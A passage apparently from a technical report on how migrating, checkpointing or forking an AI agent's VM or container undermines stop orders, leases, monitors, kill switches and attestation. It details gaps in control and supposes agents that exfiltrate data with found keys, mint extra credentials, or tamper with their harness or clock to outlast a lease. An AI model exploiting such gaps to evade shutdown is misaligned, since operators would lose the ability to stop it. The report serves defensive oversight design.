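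The blocking has also caused a long network outage, which Red Hat traced to a type of high-speed port. On these ports, the guest itself makes the announcement, in a different format that OVN did not recognise, so OVN kept the port closed for longer than necessary. OpenStack now skips the blocking for those ports.

### When the rules arrive late

Older versions of this process ran the steps in the wrong order. Without the new setting, Neutron sends Nova a ready signal before the rules exist, which OpenStack's documentation calls a "fake" event. Hoffmann, in *[ovn] No connection to VM during live-migration*, reported that machines in a large cloud were unreachable for 4 to 20 seconds after a move. That is hundreds of times longer than the pause in the worked example, so the network rather than the memory determined how long the machines were out of contact.

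A different Neutron setup without OVN had a related fault. A developer explained on Launchpad that Neutron sent the ready signal on many occasions, and that one reached Nova during a migration only "by pure chance". Nova then resumed the machine before the destination had written its rules. The developers have since released a fix.

In all these reports the machine lost its connection, and none describes an agent or other program getting unfiltered access. This is probably because the same software writes the rules that forward traffic and those that filter it, so without them the port carries no traffic. On a host where the network connection works independently of the firewall, the same delay could leave the machine connected and unfiltered. An operator can find out which happens by holding back the rules on a test host, moving a machine there and trying to reach a forbidden address from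 it.

A lost connection can weaken an operator's control. In Launchpad's *race condition on port binding vs instance being resumed for live-migrations*, the packets announcing the machine's new location were lost, so the network kept sending its traffic to the old host. The machine stayed unreachable until somebody resent those packets or the machine sent traffic itself. During that time, a stop command sent over the network would not reach the harness, although the agent could still run local commands. The operator can avoid this problem by sending the command to the hypervisor instead, if they know which host to contact.

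The central record may not help with that. A user who moved a machine twice reported to Red Hat that one field in OVN's database named the same host both times. The software had taken the first host on its list of links for the port, not the one where the machine was running. Other records may well have been correct, but a kill switch that relied on this field could have sent its command to the wrong host. OpenStack's *Live-migration* also warns that a failed move can leave behind an inactive link, which blocks further moves until an administrator deletes it. During an incident, this could delay an operator who wants to move a misbehaving agent to an isolated host.

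According to the same documentation, in the setup without OVN, Neutron activates the link to the destination only after the migration has finished. With pre-copy the delay is short, but with post-copy the machine may run on the destination for some time while the network still associates it with the source.

### Monitors that cannot follow the machine

Some operators run intrusion detection on the host, outside the virtual machine (VM), so that an attacker who takes over the VM cannot disable it. The detector inspects the VM's memory, disk or traffic. More than a decade ago, researchers were studying what happens to the detector when the VM migrates.

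Kourai and Utsunomiya (2013), in *Synchronized Co-migration of Virtual Machines for IDS Offloading in Clouds*, pointed out that such a detector cannot keep watching a machine that has moved to another host. Their system, VMCoupler, migrates the detector together with the machine. Synchronizing the two moves is important because the agent goes unwatched for a time if the detector arrives later. Starting a fresh detector at the destination is simpler, but it would lack the old one's counts, as a fresh Sandlock supervisor does. If the detector raises an alarm after, say, ten failed logins, an agent that had made nine before the move would start again from zero.

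Migrating a virtual machine can also disconnect its remote console. Cloud providers offer these consoles so that users can manage a machine from outside when its own network or software has failed, and the connection usually goes through a server on the host. *Virtual Machine Co-migration for Out-of-band Remote Management* (Kawahara and Kourai, 2016) describes how that server on the source host shuts down when the machine migrates, which ends the session. An operator who was using the console to stop an agent would have to reconnect through the new host.

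*Transparent IDS Offloading for Split-Memory Virtual Machines* (Yamato, Kourai and Saadawi, 2020) later studied a harder case, using outside detectors for machines with so much memory that migration divides it into pieces. These research systems predate the current generation of AI agents. They show that a monitor can be made to follow a machine, but not that cloud providers do this.

### Controls tied to a place

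*When Virtual is Harder than Real* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2005) argued that virtual machines undermine security that depends on computers staying where they are. Many organisations identified a computer by its network hardware address or by the socket it was plugged into. But virtual machines often choose a random hardware address, and they can move to a host plugged into a different socket. Shutting off a socket to stop one bad virtual machine also disconnects every other virtual machine on that host, and it fails to stop the bad one if it has already moved.

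They also argued that mobility increases the number of computers that an owner has to trust. A physical machine depends on its own hardware and software, while a virtual machine depends on every host it has run on, because any of them could have altered it. Those hosts may also have kept some of its memory, including keys and passwords. If an operator discovers that one host was compromised last month, every agent that passed through it is suspect, and the operator needs a record of past moves to identify those agents.

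They proposed putting a layer of trusted software under the virtual machines on every host to enforce rules that an administrator sets centrally. The layer would contain the firewall and other security functions, track each virtual machine's identity and owner, and limit which hosts each one could run on. A host could use ordinary authentication or attestation to prove that it was running the layer.

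Garfinkel and Rosenblum relied on their own experience and on anecdotes because there were no published studies of how organisations used virtual machines, but their argument has held up well. OpenStack's port rules follow much the same plan. The rules belong to the machine's port, the central store keeps them, and each host applies them when the machine arrives. If an operator tightens a rule during the 16 seconds of copying, a destination that takes its rules from the central store should receive the change, whereas one that received a copy of the source's rules before the move would not.

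The weak point is that every host must run the layer. A company can arrange this within its own data centre, but it's much harder between two cloud providers, or between a developer's laptop and a cloud, where the two sides may not support the same kinds of rules. Central rules also don't include changes an administrator made by hand on one host. For example, if someone adds an emergency block to the source host's firewall at night, it is easy to forget when the machine moves the next morning.

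### Machines with attached accelerators

A virtual machine with a graphics processor or another accelerator often cannot live-migrate, because operators usually give the machine direct access to the device for speed. The hypervisor may be unable to read the device's own memory and registers, so it cannot send them to the destination. The device can also write directly into the machine's memory. Clark and colleagues' system misses these writes because its hypervisor finds changed pages by making memory read-only and catching the processor's attempts to write to it. The destination also needs a compatible device that nobody else is using. OpenStack's documentation describes a similar limit for network devices, where the migration fails before it starts if the destination lacks a device that the machine's definition requires.

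Some manufacturers have added ways to save a device's state and reload it on another device, though the devices and drivers generally have to match. Confidential VMs are difficult to move because the host cannot read the memory it is supposed to copy. A virtual TPM (a software version of a security chip) adds keys that have to be moved separately.

Most agents do not need an accelerator, because the model runs elsewhere as a service. The limit affects operators who run a model in the same virtual machine as the agent, perhaps to keep private data on their own hardware. Unless the device supports migration, they have to shut the machine down and restart it on another host. The cloud provider's maintenance policy determines how much warning they get. As with a fresh container sandbox, the agent loses its running processes but starts under the destination's current rules. The shutdown also erases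 any control that existed only in the old machine's memory.

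## Stopping an agent that may be moving: the argument from distributed systems

A stop order has to name something, and several of the names that operators use go out of date when an agent moves. An operator who sees an agent deleting the wrong files could direct the order at:

- a process number, which means nothing on any other host. Once the agent has left, the old host may give the same number to an unrelated program;
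- a container or virtual machine on a particular host, which works while the workload stays there;
- a workload identity, such as the name of a pod, which the orchestrator looks up to find the host;
- a credential that the agent uses, such as a key to cloud storage;
- the agent's access to the model.

A command that names a process, machine or workload stops a running program, so it has to reach the host the agent is on. Revoking a credential or model access doesn't require finding the agent, but it only takes away something the agent uses.

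A workload identity is only as reliable as the lookup behind it, as the wrong host name in OVN's database showed. In Kubernetes, a restored pod has a new unique ID, so a stop order that uses the old ID misses it. If the order uses only the pod's name, it applies to whichever pod has that name now.

### One stop order at each stage of a move

Suppose the operator tells the hypervisor to destroy the agent's virtual machine, which ends the harness and every script running inside. In the earlier example of a 16 GB machine, the copying takes about 16 seconds and the blackout 0.02 seconds. The host that has to receive the order changes along the way:

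| When the order arrives | Where the agent is running | Who must receive the order | What survives if only the source receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | Source | Source | Nothing, unless the orchestrator starts a replacement |
| During pre-copy | Source | Source | Part of the agent's memory at the destination, which cannot run |
| In the blackout | Neither host | Both hosts, or the software in charge of the move | Possibly the whole agent, which resumes at the destination |
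| After the switch | Destination | Destination | The whole agent |
| During post-copy | Destination | Destination | An agent that runs until it needs a page that never arrived |

If a shutdown order arrives during the blackout and the source destroys the machine before sending the last pages, the move fails and the agent is gone. If the source has already sent them, the destination has everything it needs to resume the agent. But few orders will arrive in those 0.02 seconds. An operator is more likely to look up the host during the copying, take half a minute to log in, and send the order to a host that the agent has already left.

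The old host then replies that it has no such machine. Many stop scripts treat that reply as success, which is reasonable if workloads never move. If they do, a stop should count as complete only when a host confirms that it ended this workload or the operator has checked every host that could have it.

During post-copy, destroying the pages left on the source also breaks the agent eventually, because they have not yet been copied to the destination. But the agent can do a lot before it needs one of them, so the operator should stop the machine on the destination first and then delete the pages on the source. At any stage, a late order does not restore files the agent has already deleted or recall messages it has sent.

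Operators can avoid the race by storing the agent's location and any stop order in one central record. Before a host resumes the agent, it must change the record from "moving" to "running here", and the change fails if the record already contains a stop order. If a stop order arrives before the change, the agent never resumes, and if it arrives after, the record names the right host. The source host must follow the same rule before resuming its own copy after a failed move.

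### Three separate failures

If a stop order reaches only the old host after the agent has left, the agent is still running in one other place and the operator has to find it. The central record deals with this case.

A saved copy that restarts later is harder to guard against, because the original stop order worked and a person or program then restarted the agent from a checkpoint. In Kubernetes, deleting a pod also deletes its record, so a later restore has no stop order to check. The operator can delete the checkpoints and also keep a permanent list of stopped agents that the restore software must check.

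Two copies can run at once because somebody forked the agent, or because the orchestrator wrongly concluded that the original had died and started a replacement. Stopping one copy leaves the other at work, perhaps with the same name and the same keys. An operator needs a record of every copy made from a saved state, or some way to make all but one of them useless. (Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential VMs, has a single-instance rule for migration, which belongs with attestation.)

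In all three cases, the agent keeps running unless an order reaches it. A lease instead requires the agent to stop unless it keeps hearing from the operator.

### How a lease works

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. It defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program file and gets a 10-second lease on it, during which it can use its copy without checking with the file server. Before installing a new version of the program, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it cannot reach one of them, it waits for that lease to expire and then proceeds.

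An operator can apply the same idea to an agent by granting it a lease to run, which the agent's host has to renew with the operator every few seconds. To stop the agent, the operator refuses the renewal. The agent then stops when the lease expires, even if the operator cannot reach its host or does not know which host it is on.

Short leases stop an agent sooner but need more frequent renewal. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton measured, keeping copies consistent with a 10-second lease took a tenth of the traffic it would take if every read required a check. Renewing one agent's lease every few seconds would add very little traffic compared with what passes between the harness and the model. The larger drawback is probably that a brief network fault would halt every agent that failed to renew in time.

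A lease server also has to honour its leases after a crash. The simplest method Gray and Cheriton describe is for the server to record the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after restarting, wait that long before allowing any writes. A server that grants leases to agents should also save its stop orders to disk, or it might restart and renew the lease of an agent that an operator had stopped.

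### How long to wait before treating a lease as lapsed

An operator who has not heard from an agent's host may still want to start a replacement or tell others that the agent has stopped. Waiting exactly the length of the lease is not quite enough, because the two sides measure time on different clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that the dangerous errors are a holder's clock that runs slow and a grantor's clock that runs fast, while the opposite errors only cause extra traffic. Their method requires at least a known limit on how far the clocks drift, which determines how long the operator must wait.

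Let $L$ be the length of the lease, and suppose that each clock gains or loses at most $r$ seconds per real second. In the worst case, the holder's clock advances only $1-r$ seconds each second, so the holder believes the lease is valid for

$$\frac{L}{1-r}$$

real seconds. Meanwhile, the grantor's clock may advance $1+r$ seconds each second. By the time the holder stops, the grantor's clock could therefore show that

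$$W = \frac{L(1+r)}{1-r}$$

seconds have passed, and the grantor has to wait until its own clock reaches $W$. For a 30-second lease and a drift of 1 percent, the holder may continue for 30.3 real seconds, and the grantor has to wait $30 \times 1.01 / 0.99$, or about 30.6 seconds. Most computer clocks are much more accurate than this, so the extra wait is usually tiny.

The calculation assumes that the holder starts counting no later than the grantor does. The holder can ensure this by counting from when it sent its request. If it counts from when the reply arrived, a slow reply extends the lease. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the holder subtracts the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the lease term.

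A move can break the assumption about drift. Depending on the settings, the clock inside a virtual machine or restored container may stand still while the workload is paused, which makes it the slow holder's clock in an extreme form. If the pause lasts $P$ seconds, the grantor has to wait

$$W = \left(\frac{L}{1-r} + P\right)(1+r)$$

seconds. With the 5-second blackout from the earlier example of a large compilation, the wait rises from 30.6 seconds to about 35.7. For a checkpoint there is no useful value of $P$, because someone might restore the agent next month with 20 seconds left on its lease, according to its own clock. Restore software should therefore discard any saved lease and make the agent obtain a new one.

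Gray and Cheriton's guarantee also does not cover Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily or dishonestly. An agent with administrator rights in its sandbox could alter the harness or the clock so that its lease never seemed to end. The program that enforces the lease therefore has to run outside the workload, for example on the host, where it can pause the whole machine.

### Why a paused agent can act on a lapsed lease

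Even an honest program with a correct clock can act too late. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a client that obtains a lease on a file, reads it, changes it and writes it back. If the client pauses before writing and its lease expires, another client may change the file in the meantime. When the first client resumes, it overwrites the newer version without detecting that its lease has expired. HBase, a distributed database, used to have this bug.

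Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the client can pause between the check and the write. Kleppmann lists many causes of such pauses, including memory clean-up by the programming language (which sometimes took minutes), a slow disk and too many programs competing for the processor. The blackout in a live migration can also cause a pause. Even if the client never pauses, the network can delay a request it sent in time. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

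An agent with permission to update a company's customer database could send an update after its lease expires. For example, the harness checks the lease, finds 2 seconds left and prepares the update. The hypervisor then pauses the machine for 5 seconds to finish a move. When the machine resumes, the harness sends the update, 3 seconds after the lease expired. A host program that halts agents with expired leases would reduce the risk, but the update might leave before the program acts, so the database itself has to reject the update.

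### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's solution is to number the leases. Each time the lock service grants one, it also issues a fencing token, which is a number higher than any it issued before. The client has to include its token with every write. In his example:

1. Client 1 obtains the lease with token 33 and then pauses until the lease expires.
2. Client 2 obtains the lease with token 34 and writes to storage.
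3. Client 1 wakes and sends a write with token 33.
4. The storage server has already processed a write with token 34, so it rejects client 1's write.

The check doesn't depend on any clock or on how long client 1 was paused. etcd, a database that many systems use for locks and leases, includes small client and storage programs that let developers reproduce the fault and try the same fix. Its documentation warns that a lease alone cannot guarantee that only one client acts.

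Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a method for building locks on the Redis database, partly because it could not generate such tokens. Redlock's creator, who blogs as antirez, disputed the argument. Kleppmann conceded that some of antirez's points were good but kept his conclusions.

The simplest way to use tokens with agents is to give each host a new one when the agent arrives. Suppose the source has token 33 and the destination gets 34. Once a resource that checks tokens has received 34, a forgotten copy on the source can no longer change it. Kleppmann's example is not enough for two cases.

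A stopped agent may have no replacement. In the example, the storage server received token 34 with client 2's write. If no agent takes over, the server never receives a higher number and continues to accept 33. The operator therefore has to obtain token 34, withhold it from all agents, and send it to each resource as the new minimum.

Forks are the other case, because both copies wake up with token 33 in memory and a resource cannot distinguish them. The restore software could obtain a new token for each copy. It is safer to keep the token out of the workload and have a proxy on the host attach it, as Docker's proxy does with API keys. Then a copied workload has no token until its new host obtains one. (One tested protocol for moving agents numbers successive "authority epochs"; its results belong with the experiments.)

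Tokens also need a reliable issuer whose numbers always increase. Kleppmann notes that a counter on one machine may be lost if the machine fails, and separate counters on several machines would go out of sync. He recommends an established coordination system such as ZooKeeper. If an agent moves between two cloud companies, both have to use the same issuer, which is as much a commercial problem as a technical one.

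A bigger practical limit of fencing is that most websites and email services an agent might use do not check tokens. A company can add the check to its own databases, or send all of its agents' outside requests through a gateway that checks tokens. A service that does not check tokens is still unprotected if the agent can reach it without going through the gateway.

### When Kubernetes loses contact with a host

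Kubernetes calls each host a node, although a node can be a virtual machine. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, the kubelet on each node renews a lease every 10 seconds. If the control plane (the central software that manages the cluster) receives nothing from a node for 50 seconds, it marks the node's condition as "Unknown". According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it then waits another 5 minutes by default before submitting the first request to evict the node's pods. Nearly six minutes can pass between the last renewal and that request.

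A Kubernetes node lease differs from Gray and Cheriton's in that it shows the node is alive and doesn't give the pods a permission to run that could lapse. If a network fault cuts off a node, its lease goes stale but its pods keep running.

Kubernetes slows or stops evictions in a large outage, because the fault may lie in the network rather than in the nodes. It normally evicts pods from at most one node every 10 seconds. If at least 55 percent of the nodes in a zone look unhealthy, it slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer. If every node in every zone looks unhealthy, it evicts nothing. This is sensible for keeping services available, but it means that Kubernetes may never start to automatically evict a misbehaving agent during a network failure.

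An eviction request cannot end a process on a node that nobody can reach. The pod enters a "Terminating" or "Unknown" state and stays there. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* gives only three ways for the pod's record to disappear:

- the kubelet regains contact, kills the pod and removes the record;
- an administrator or the control plane deletes the record of the node;
- a user force-deletes the pod.

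Only the kubelet's own report shows that the process has ended. Force deletion removes the pod's record immediately, without waiting for that report. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a user who force deletes a pod is asserting that it will never again contact the others in its group. If the user is wrong, the old agent is still running but no longer appears in the list of pods.

This matters most for a StatefulSet, a Kubernetes arrangement in which each pod has a fixed identity that no other pod should share. Once the old record is gone, Kubernetes can create a replacement with the same name. An agent that runs this way could then have two copies with the same identity and a claim to the same files.

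### Powering off or isolating the host

To be sure that an agent on an unreachable node has stopped, the operator has to act on the node itself. In a cloud, the control plane can help by checking with the provider whether the node's virtual machine still exists and removing the node if it does not. A missing virtual machine is much better evidence that the agent has stopped than an unresponsive node.

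Kubernetes (2023) describes a manual procedure for handling a node that has failed without a proper shutdown. The operator first verifies that the node is off and not restarting, then marks it "out of service". Kubernetes then force-deletes the node's pods, detaches their storage and lets replacements start on another node. Kubernetes' *KEP-2268*, the design proposal for this feature, expresses the hope of automating the manual steps later.

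This procedure depends on the operator correctly checking that the node is down. Red Hat's *Detach volumes after non-graceful node shutdown* warns that marking a node that is still up can corrupt the file system. With an agent, the operator may also stop looking for it because it no longer appears in the list of pods, even though it could still be running.

An operator who cannot cut a node's power can isolate the node instead. Red Hat's *Recovery for StatefulSet pods* allows a force deletion once the node is powered off or its communication has been cut off. Dell Technologies' *Kubernetes Node Non-Graceful Shutdown and Remediation* describes a product that first cuts off a failed node's access, then detaches its storage and force-deletes the pod. This order is right because the old copy loses access before a new one can start.

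Isolation leaves the agent running, however, so it can still change files on the node's own disk and may carry on where it left off if somebody later reconnects the network. Blocking only storage is even weaker, because the agent could still send data over the network. Powering off the node ends the process, but it also stops every other workload there and destroys any evidence in the agent's memory.

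### Kill switches and where they work

"Kill switch" refers to quite different mechanisms in different agent products. In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, it is a function in a Python library. *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for the toolkit, calls this function with an agent's ID, a session ID and a reason such as "manual" or "rate limit". The library then reverses the agent's unfinished steps, for example by closing a pull request the agent had opened, or passes them to a substitute agent that the operator registered in advance.

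Handing over work is useful when an agent has crashed, but an operator who wants to end the task itself should not register a substitute. Reversing steps could also interfere with a second copy still working on the same pull request. The tutorial does not explain how the library ends an operating-system process, so operators should test whether stopping the agent also stops any script it started.

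If the library runs inside the agent's process, a live migration or a full checkpoint carries it along. A fork then has its own copy of the library, and a call to one copy does not reach the other. Operators can instead run the toolkit as a sidecar in the agent's pod or as a separate server. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* documents a related package in public preview, which is a governance library and not a hypervisor in the usual sense. The document listed a multi-host version as a goal for the second quarter of 2026.

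*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents on developers' own machines. Its kill switch applies to a microVM on a single Mac and blocks all outbound traffic except to Anthropic's API, so that Claude, the model behind the agent, keeps working. A command inside the microVM turns the switch on, and turning it off requires the user's approval.

This prevents an agent from sending data to most of the internet, but it doesn't stop the agent. Claude can keep choosing actions, and the agent can still edit or delete anything in the project folder that the microVM shares with the Mac. The switch is part of the program that runs this microVM, so someone who copied the agent's files to another machine would have to block the network again there. Many developers have no such switch. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

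Deleting a pod through the orchestrator works better across hosts, because the orchestrator assigned the pod to its host. Deletion fails for nodes the orchestrator can't reach and for copies it never created, such as one a developer started on a laptop.

| Kill switch | What the order names | After the agent moves | What it may leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library function, as in Microsoft's toolkit | An agent and a session | It travels with the process, but each fork has its own | Other copies, and possibly scripts |
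| Network cut-off on one host, as Prasakis describes | One microVM | It stays on the old host | The harness, the model's decisions and local commands |
| Deletion by the orchestrator | A pod | It works on any node the orchestrator can reach | Pods on unreachable nodes and copies made elsewhere |
| Revoking a credential | A key or account | It applies wherever the agent uses that key | All programs, and access through other credentials |
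| Refusal by the model provider | A key or customer account | It applies wherever the agent uses that provider | Scripts that have already started |

### Testing the switches that follow the agent

Revoking a credential and having the model provider refuse service each address all three failures, within limits. A copy on the wrong host, a copy restored from a checkpoint a month later, and two forks running side by side all lose access if they depend on the same key.

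Suppose an agent has found a key to a cloud storage service and started a script that uploads a folder there. If the operator revokes the key the agent uses to call its model, the agent makes no new decisions, but the upload continues. If the model's last reply requested several commands, the harness may also finish running those.

The operator then revokes the storage key. If the storage service checks the key on every request, the upload fails almost at once. But some services exchange a key for a temporary token and then check only the token's signature and expiry time, so an agent that already has a token can keep using it until it expires. And if the agent created a second key before the operator noticed, that key still works. The operator therefore has to search each service for credentials the agent created, and revoke those as well as the ones it was given.

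An agent that changes hosts may also start using a different key. After a move from a laptop to Docker's cloud, for example, it may use a key that the developer stored in the cloud, so revoking the laptop's key would stop the original but not the cloud copy. The provider could stop both by blocking the customer's whole account, if both keys belong to it, but that would also stop the customer's other agents. Neither method works on a harness that can switch to another provider or to a model on the operator's own hardware.

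SideKernel's switch has the opposite gap because it cuts the network but leaves the model available. An operator who uses both controls would stop the agent's decisions and the script's upload, but the script could still damage local files. Only ending the process or powering off the host prevents that, so the operator still has to find where the agent is running. Revoking model access first at least keeps the agent from choosing new actions during the search.

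## Attestation after a move: a formal analysis and a code audit

An operator searching for an agent could also use hardware attestation. If the agent runs in a confidential VM, a program inside that VM can request an attestation report, which identifies the processor and carries its signature. The report is much harder to forge than an entry in an orchestrator's database, but it describes the host that signed it, and the VM may since have moved. Both of the main technologies for confidential VMs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, allow a cloud provider to move the VM to another host after the report is signed.

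### What a report says about the host

A SEV-SNP report, according to Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, includes:

- a measurement, which is a hash of the memory contents the machine started with;
- the machine's policy, including whether it may migrate;
- the identifier of the chip;
- the version of the processor's own firmware and microcode;
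- an identifier for this machine and one for its migration agent, if it has one;
- a value that the requester chose.

A customer usually picks a random number for the chosen value, so a report that contains it cannot be older than the number.

The chip signs the report with a key derived from its own secret and its firmware version, and AMD certifies that key. A cloud provider can also use its own signing key, derived from a seed that AMD's key service holds. If AMD fixes a flaw, a chip that still runs the old firmware signs with a key for the old version, and customers can reject its reports. Customers depend on these version details. In 2025, after Google researchers found a way to load malicious microcode into some processors, AMD released a fix and said that a confidential VM could verify that its host had it.

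Suppose an operator checks an attestation report at 9:00, sees that the host's firmware is patched, and sends the agent a database password. At 9:10 the provider moves the agent's virtual machine to a host with unpatched firmware. The password is now in the memory of a host the operator never checked, and the 9:00 report still has a valid signature. The operator can't rely on the agent to report the move either. Under TDX, for example, the virtual machine takes no part in its own migration and is not notified of it.

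Another limit is that the measurement covers only what the machine started with. If the starting image included the operator's approval rules, the report shows that they were there at launch. An agent with administrator rights could have changed them since without changing the measurement.

### AMD's migration agent

In AMD's earlier versions of SEV, the firmware on the source host had to check the firmware on the destination before sending anything. In 2019 Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that an attacker could exploit a weak signature check to extract a chip's keys and then pose as a genuine destination. SEV-SNP assigns this check to a *migration agent*, a separate confidential virtual machine (not an AI agent) that runs on the host and cannot itself migrate. Each virtual machine has at most one migration agent, though many can share the same one.

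The migration agent supplies a root key when a machine starts, and it enforces the machine's migration policy. Four keys matter here:

| Key | What it does | What happens to it in a move |
|---|---|---|
| Chip signing key | Signs attestation reports | It stays with the chip, and the destination uses its own |
| Root key | Lets the machine derive further keys, for example to encrypt its disk | It travels with the machine |
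| Communication key | Encrypts messages between the machine and the processor's firmware | It travels with the machine |
| Offline encryption key | Encrypts the machine's memory when the host saves it to disk | It travels with the machine |

The root key lets a machine open its encrypted disk after a move. If the machine derived its disk key from the chip instead, it would get a different key on every host.

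To move a machine, the firmware encrypts its memory and writes it out. The migration agent then requests the machine's context, which contains its keys and settings, from the firmware. The firmware checks that the request comes from the machine's recorded migration agent, then exports the context. The migration agent sends the context to its counterpart on the destination, where the firmware imports it, gives the machine a new report identifier and records the new migration agent.

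Vulners' *CVE 2021 26349* describes a flaw in AMD's EPYC processors in which the firmware might not assign the new identifier to an imported machine. An attacker could then trick the machine into trusting a dishonest migration agent.

An honest but compromised migration agent would also do a lot of damage. Paradžik and colleagues found that a key derived from the root key stays secret only if five other keys do: the root key, the machine's communication key, its offline encryption key, and the communication keys of the migration agents on both hosts. An attacker who takes over either migration agent can obtain the root keys of the machines that pass through it. An operator with a thousand AI agents in confidential VMs might therefore depend on a handful of migration agents to keep the VMs' root keys secret.

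AMD's specification makes the migration agent responsible for the policy but doesn't define the policy or how two migration agents send a machine's context across the network.

### What the formal analysis modelled

Paradžik and colleagues translated AMD's specification into 43 rules for Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Each rule describes one possible step, such as a machine requesting a report or the firmware exporting a context. The attacker in the model controls the network, the hypervisor and the cloud provider, can start any number of machines, and can steal keys. The attacker can't break the encryption, alter the programs the machines start from, or read or change what migration agents send each other.

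For each property, Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that violates it. Any such sequence it finds is an attack on the model. If the search finishes without finding one, the property is proved for every sequence the rules allow. The search may never finish, and the researchers spent much of their effort on 58 supporting properties that mostly help Tamarin reach an answer.

Tamarin proved 37 of the 42 security properties, including all 13 about key secrecy and all 5 about freshness, such as never encrypting two messages with the same key and counter. Four of the 18 properties about who sent a message failed, as did one of the 6 about attestation, which the researchers had not expected. All five failures concern machines whose policy allows migration, and the corresponding properties held for machines that may not migrate.

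The researchers also removed some safeguards to test whether they were necessary. Normally, the firmware stores a checksum of the machine's latest saved memory and rejects any other version. Without that check, a hostile host could roll the machine back to an earlier saved state. For an AI agent, this might restore a permission that the harness had withdrawn. In another variation, the attacker could expose the machine's communication key by resending a context that one migration agent had already sent to another. Developers of migration agents therefore have to prevent such repeats, although the specification does not say how.

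The proofs cover at most two migrations per machine, though the researchers expect that others could extend the model. The model leaves out the low-level protection of memory and guest-assisted migration, in which the machine itself helps with the move. In the model, each chip keeps the same firmware version throughout, and reports carry only the chip's own signature, never the cloud provider's.

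The researchers did not run the attacks on real hardware, because no open-source hypervisor supported live migration for SEV-SNP at the time. They do not claim that the attacks directly affect deployed systems.

### Reports that name the wrong host

The five failures have the same cause. A machine's communication key travels with it, and its messages to the firmware do not name a host. The firmware on one host can therefore process a message that the machine sent while it was on another.

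In the attestation case, the machine requests a report on host A. Before A's firmware processes the request, the provider moves the machine to host B and passes the request to B's firmware, which signs a report containing B's chip identifier and firmware version. The customer receives a genuine report about B and wrongly concludes that the machine was on B when it made the request.

The property that failed says roughly this. If a customer verifies a report about machine $m$ that names chip $c$ at time $t$, then $m$ requested it on the same chip at some earlier time:

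$$\mathrm{Verify}(m, c, t) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\ \mathrm{Request}(m, c, t')$$

A weaker version holds:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(m, c, t) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, c', t' < t:\ \mathrm{Request}(m, c', t')$$

Here $c'$ may be a different chip from $c$. Both versions assume that the attacker has not stolen the relevant keys. The report still proves that the right machine requested it on some host, so an attacker can't use this weakness to make it look as if an agent ran when it didn't. But during an investigation, an operator who relied on the chip identifier might collect logs from the wrong host.

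The other four failures are similar. A request for a report or a derived key can reach the wrong host's firmware, and a reply from the old host can reach the machine after it has moved.

Generating a new communication key after every move would prevent all five. But the key is also in the machine's own memory, so the firmware would have to change that memory during the import. The researchers could not see how to do this without restarting the machine, so they hesitate to recommend this fix.

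### Moving back and forth

A dishonest provider can hide vulnerable firmware without misdirecting any messages. It can run the machine on a vulnerable host, move it to a patched host shortly before the machine requests a report, and then move it back. Every report the customer receives is genuine and identifies a patched host, although the agent does nearly all its work on the vulnerable one. More frequent reports would make this harder but would not rule it out.

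Paradžik and colleagues propose that the migration agent prevent this by refusing unsuitable destinations. When they added a check to their model that the source and destination have the same firmware version, the back-and-forth attack was no longer possible. They want AMD to write such a policy into the specification and to explain that, when migration is allowed, the chip identifier and firmware version in a report depend on how the migration agent behaves.

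An exact match is too strict for everyday use, because providers often move machines to get them off hosts that need an update. The researchers say a practical rule would only stop the firmware version from going down, so a provider could move an agent from vulnerable firmware to patched firmware but not back. But this rule gives the customer a weaker guarantee. A new report would show the patched version even if someone had already copied the agent's keys or altered its harness on the old host. The operator still needs a record of where the machine has been, as Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued about ordinary virtual machines.

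The researchers also suggest that a report could list the platforms on which a machine may run. This would suit many operators better than a chip identifier, which goes out of date the next time the machine moves. Operators usually care less about which of a provider's thousand hosts is running the agent than about whether all of them are acceptable.

The researchers disclosed their findings to AMD, but AMD does not seem to have responded publicly. AMD's list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, has entries up to June 2026, and none of their titles refers to the analysis. AMD publishes notices about outside research even when it believes its products are unaffected, so a notice would have been natural here. It may have replied privately or considered the issue one for the migration agent's developers.

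AMD has since disclosed a fault in how its firmware enforced one migration rule, which lets a customer require that a machine stay on the same processor socket as its migration agent. According to AMD (2026), a malicious hypervisor could exploit a memory error in the firmware to start a migrated machine on a different socket. AMD rated the severity at 4.6 out of 10. The flaw is minor, but it shows that the destination host can fail to enforce a rule even when the rule migrates with the machine.

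### How Intel TDX moves a protected machine

TDX also uses a separate confidential VM to supervise a move. Intel calls it a migration TD (TD, or trust domain, is Intel's name for a confidential VM), and this section calls it the migration service VM. The TDX module, a piece of Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor, does the encryption and keeps the hypervisor out. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, describe the process:

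1. When the source host creates the machine, it binds a migration service VM to it. This happens before the module completes the machine's measurement.
2. For the move, the destination's hypervisor prepares an empty machine with a migration service VM of its own.
3. The two service VMs check each other's attestation evidence against a migration policy. The policy covers the attributes a machine may have, the acceptable security versions and the version of the migration protocol.
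4. They exchange session keys that the TDX modules on the two hosts have generated.
5. The source module exports the machine's fixed settings and then its memory, all encrypted. The hypervisors carry the data between the hosts without being able to read it. The machine keeps running.
6. The source module pauses the machine and exports the rest of its state, including any memory that has changed since the earlier copy.
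7. The source issues a start token. Once the destination has accepted it, the source can no longer run the machine. The destination then commits to the import, after which it can start the machine.
8. Any remaining memory follows while the machine runs on the destination, as in ordinary post-copy migration.

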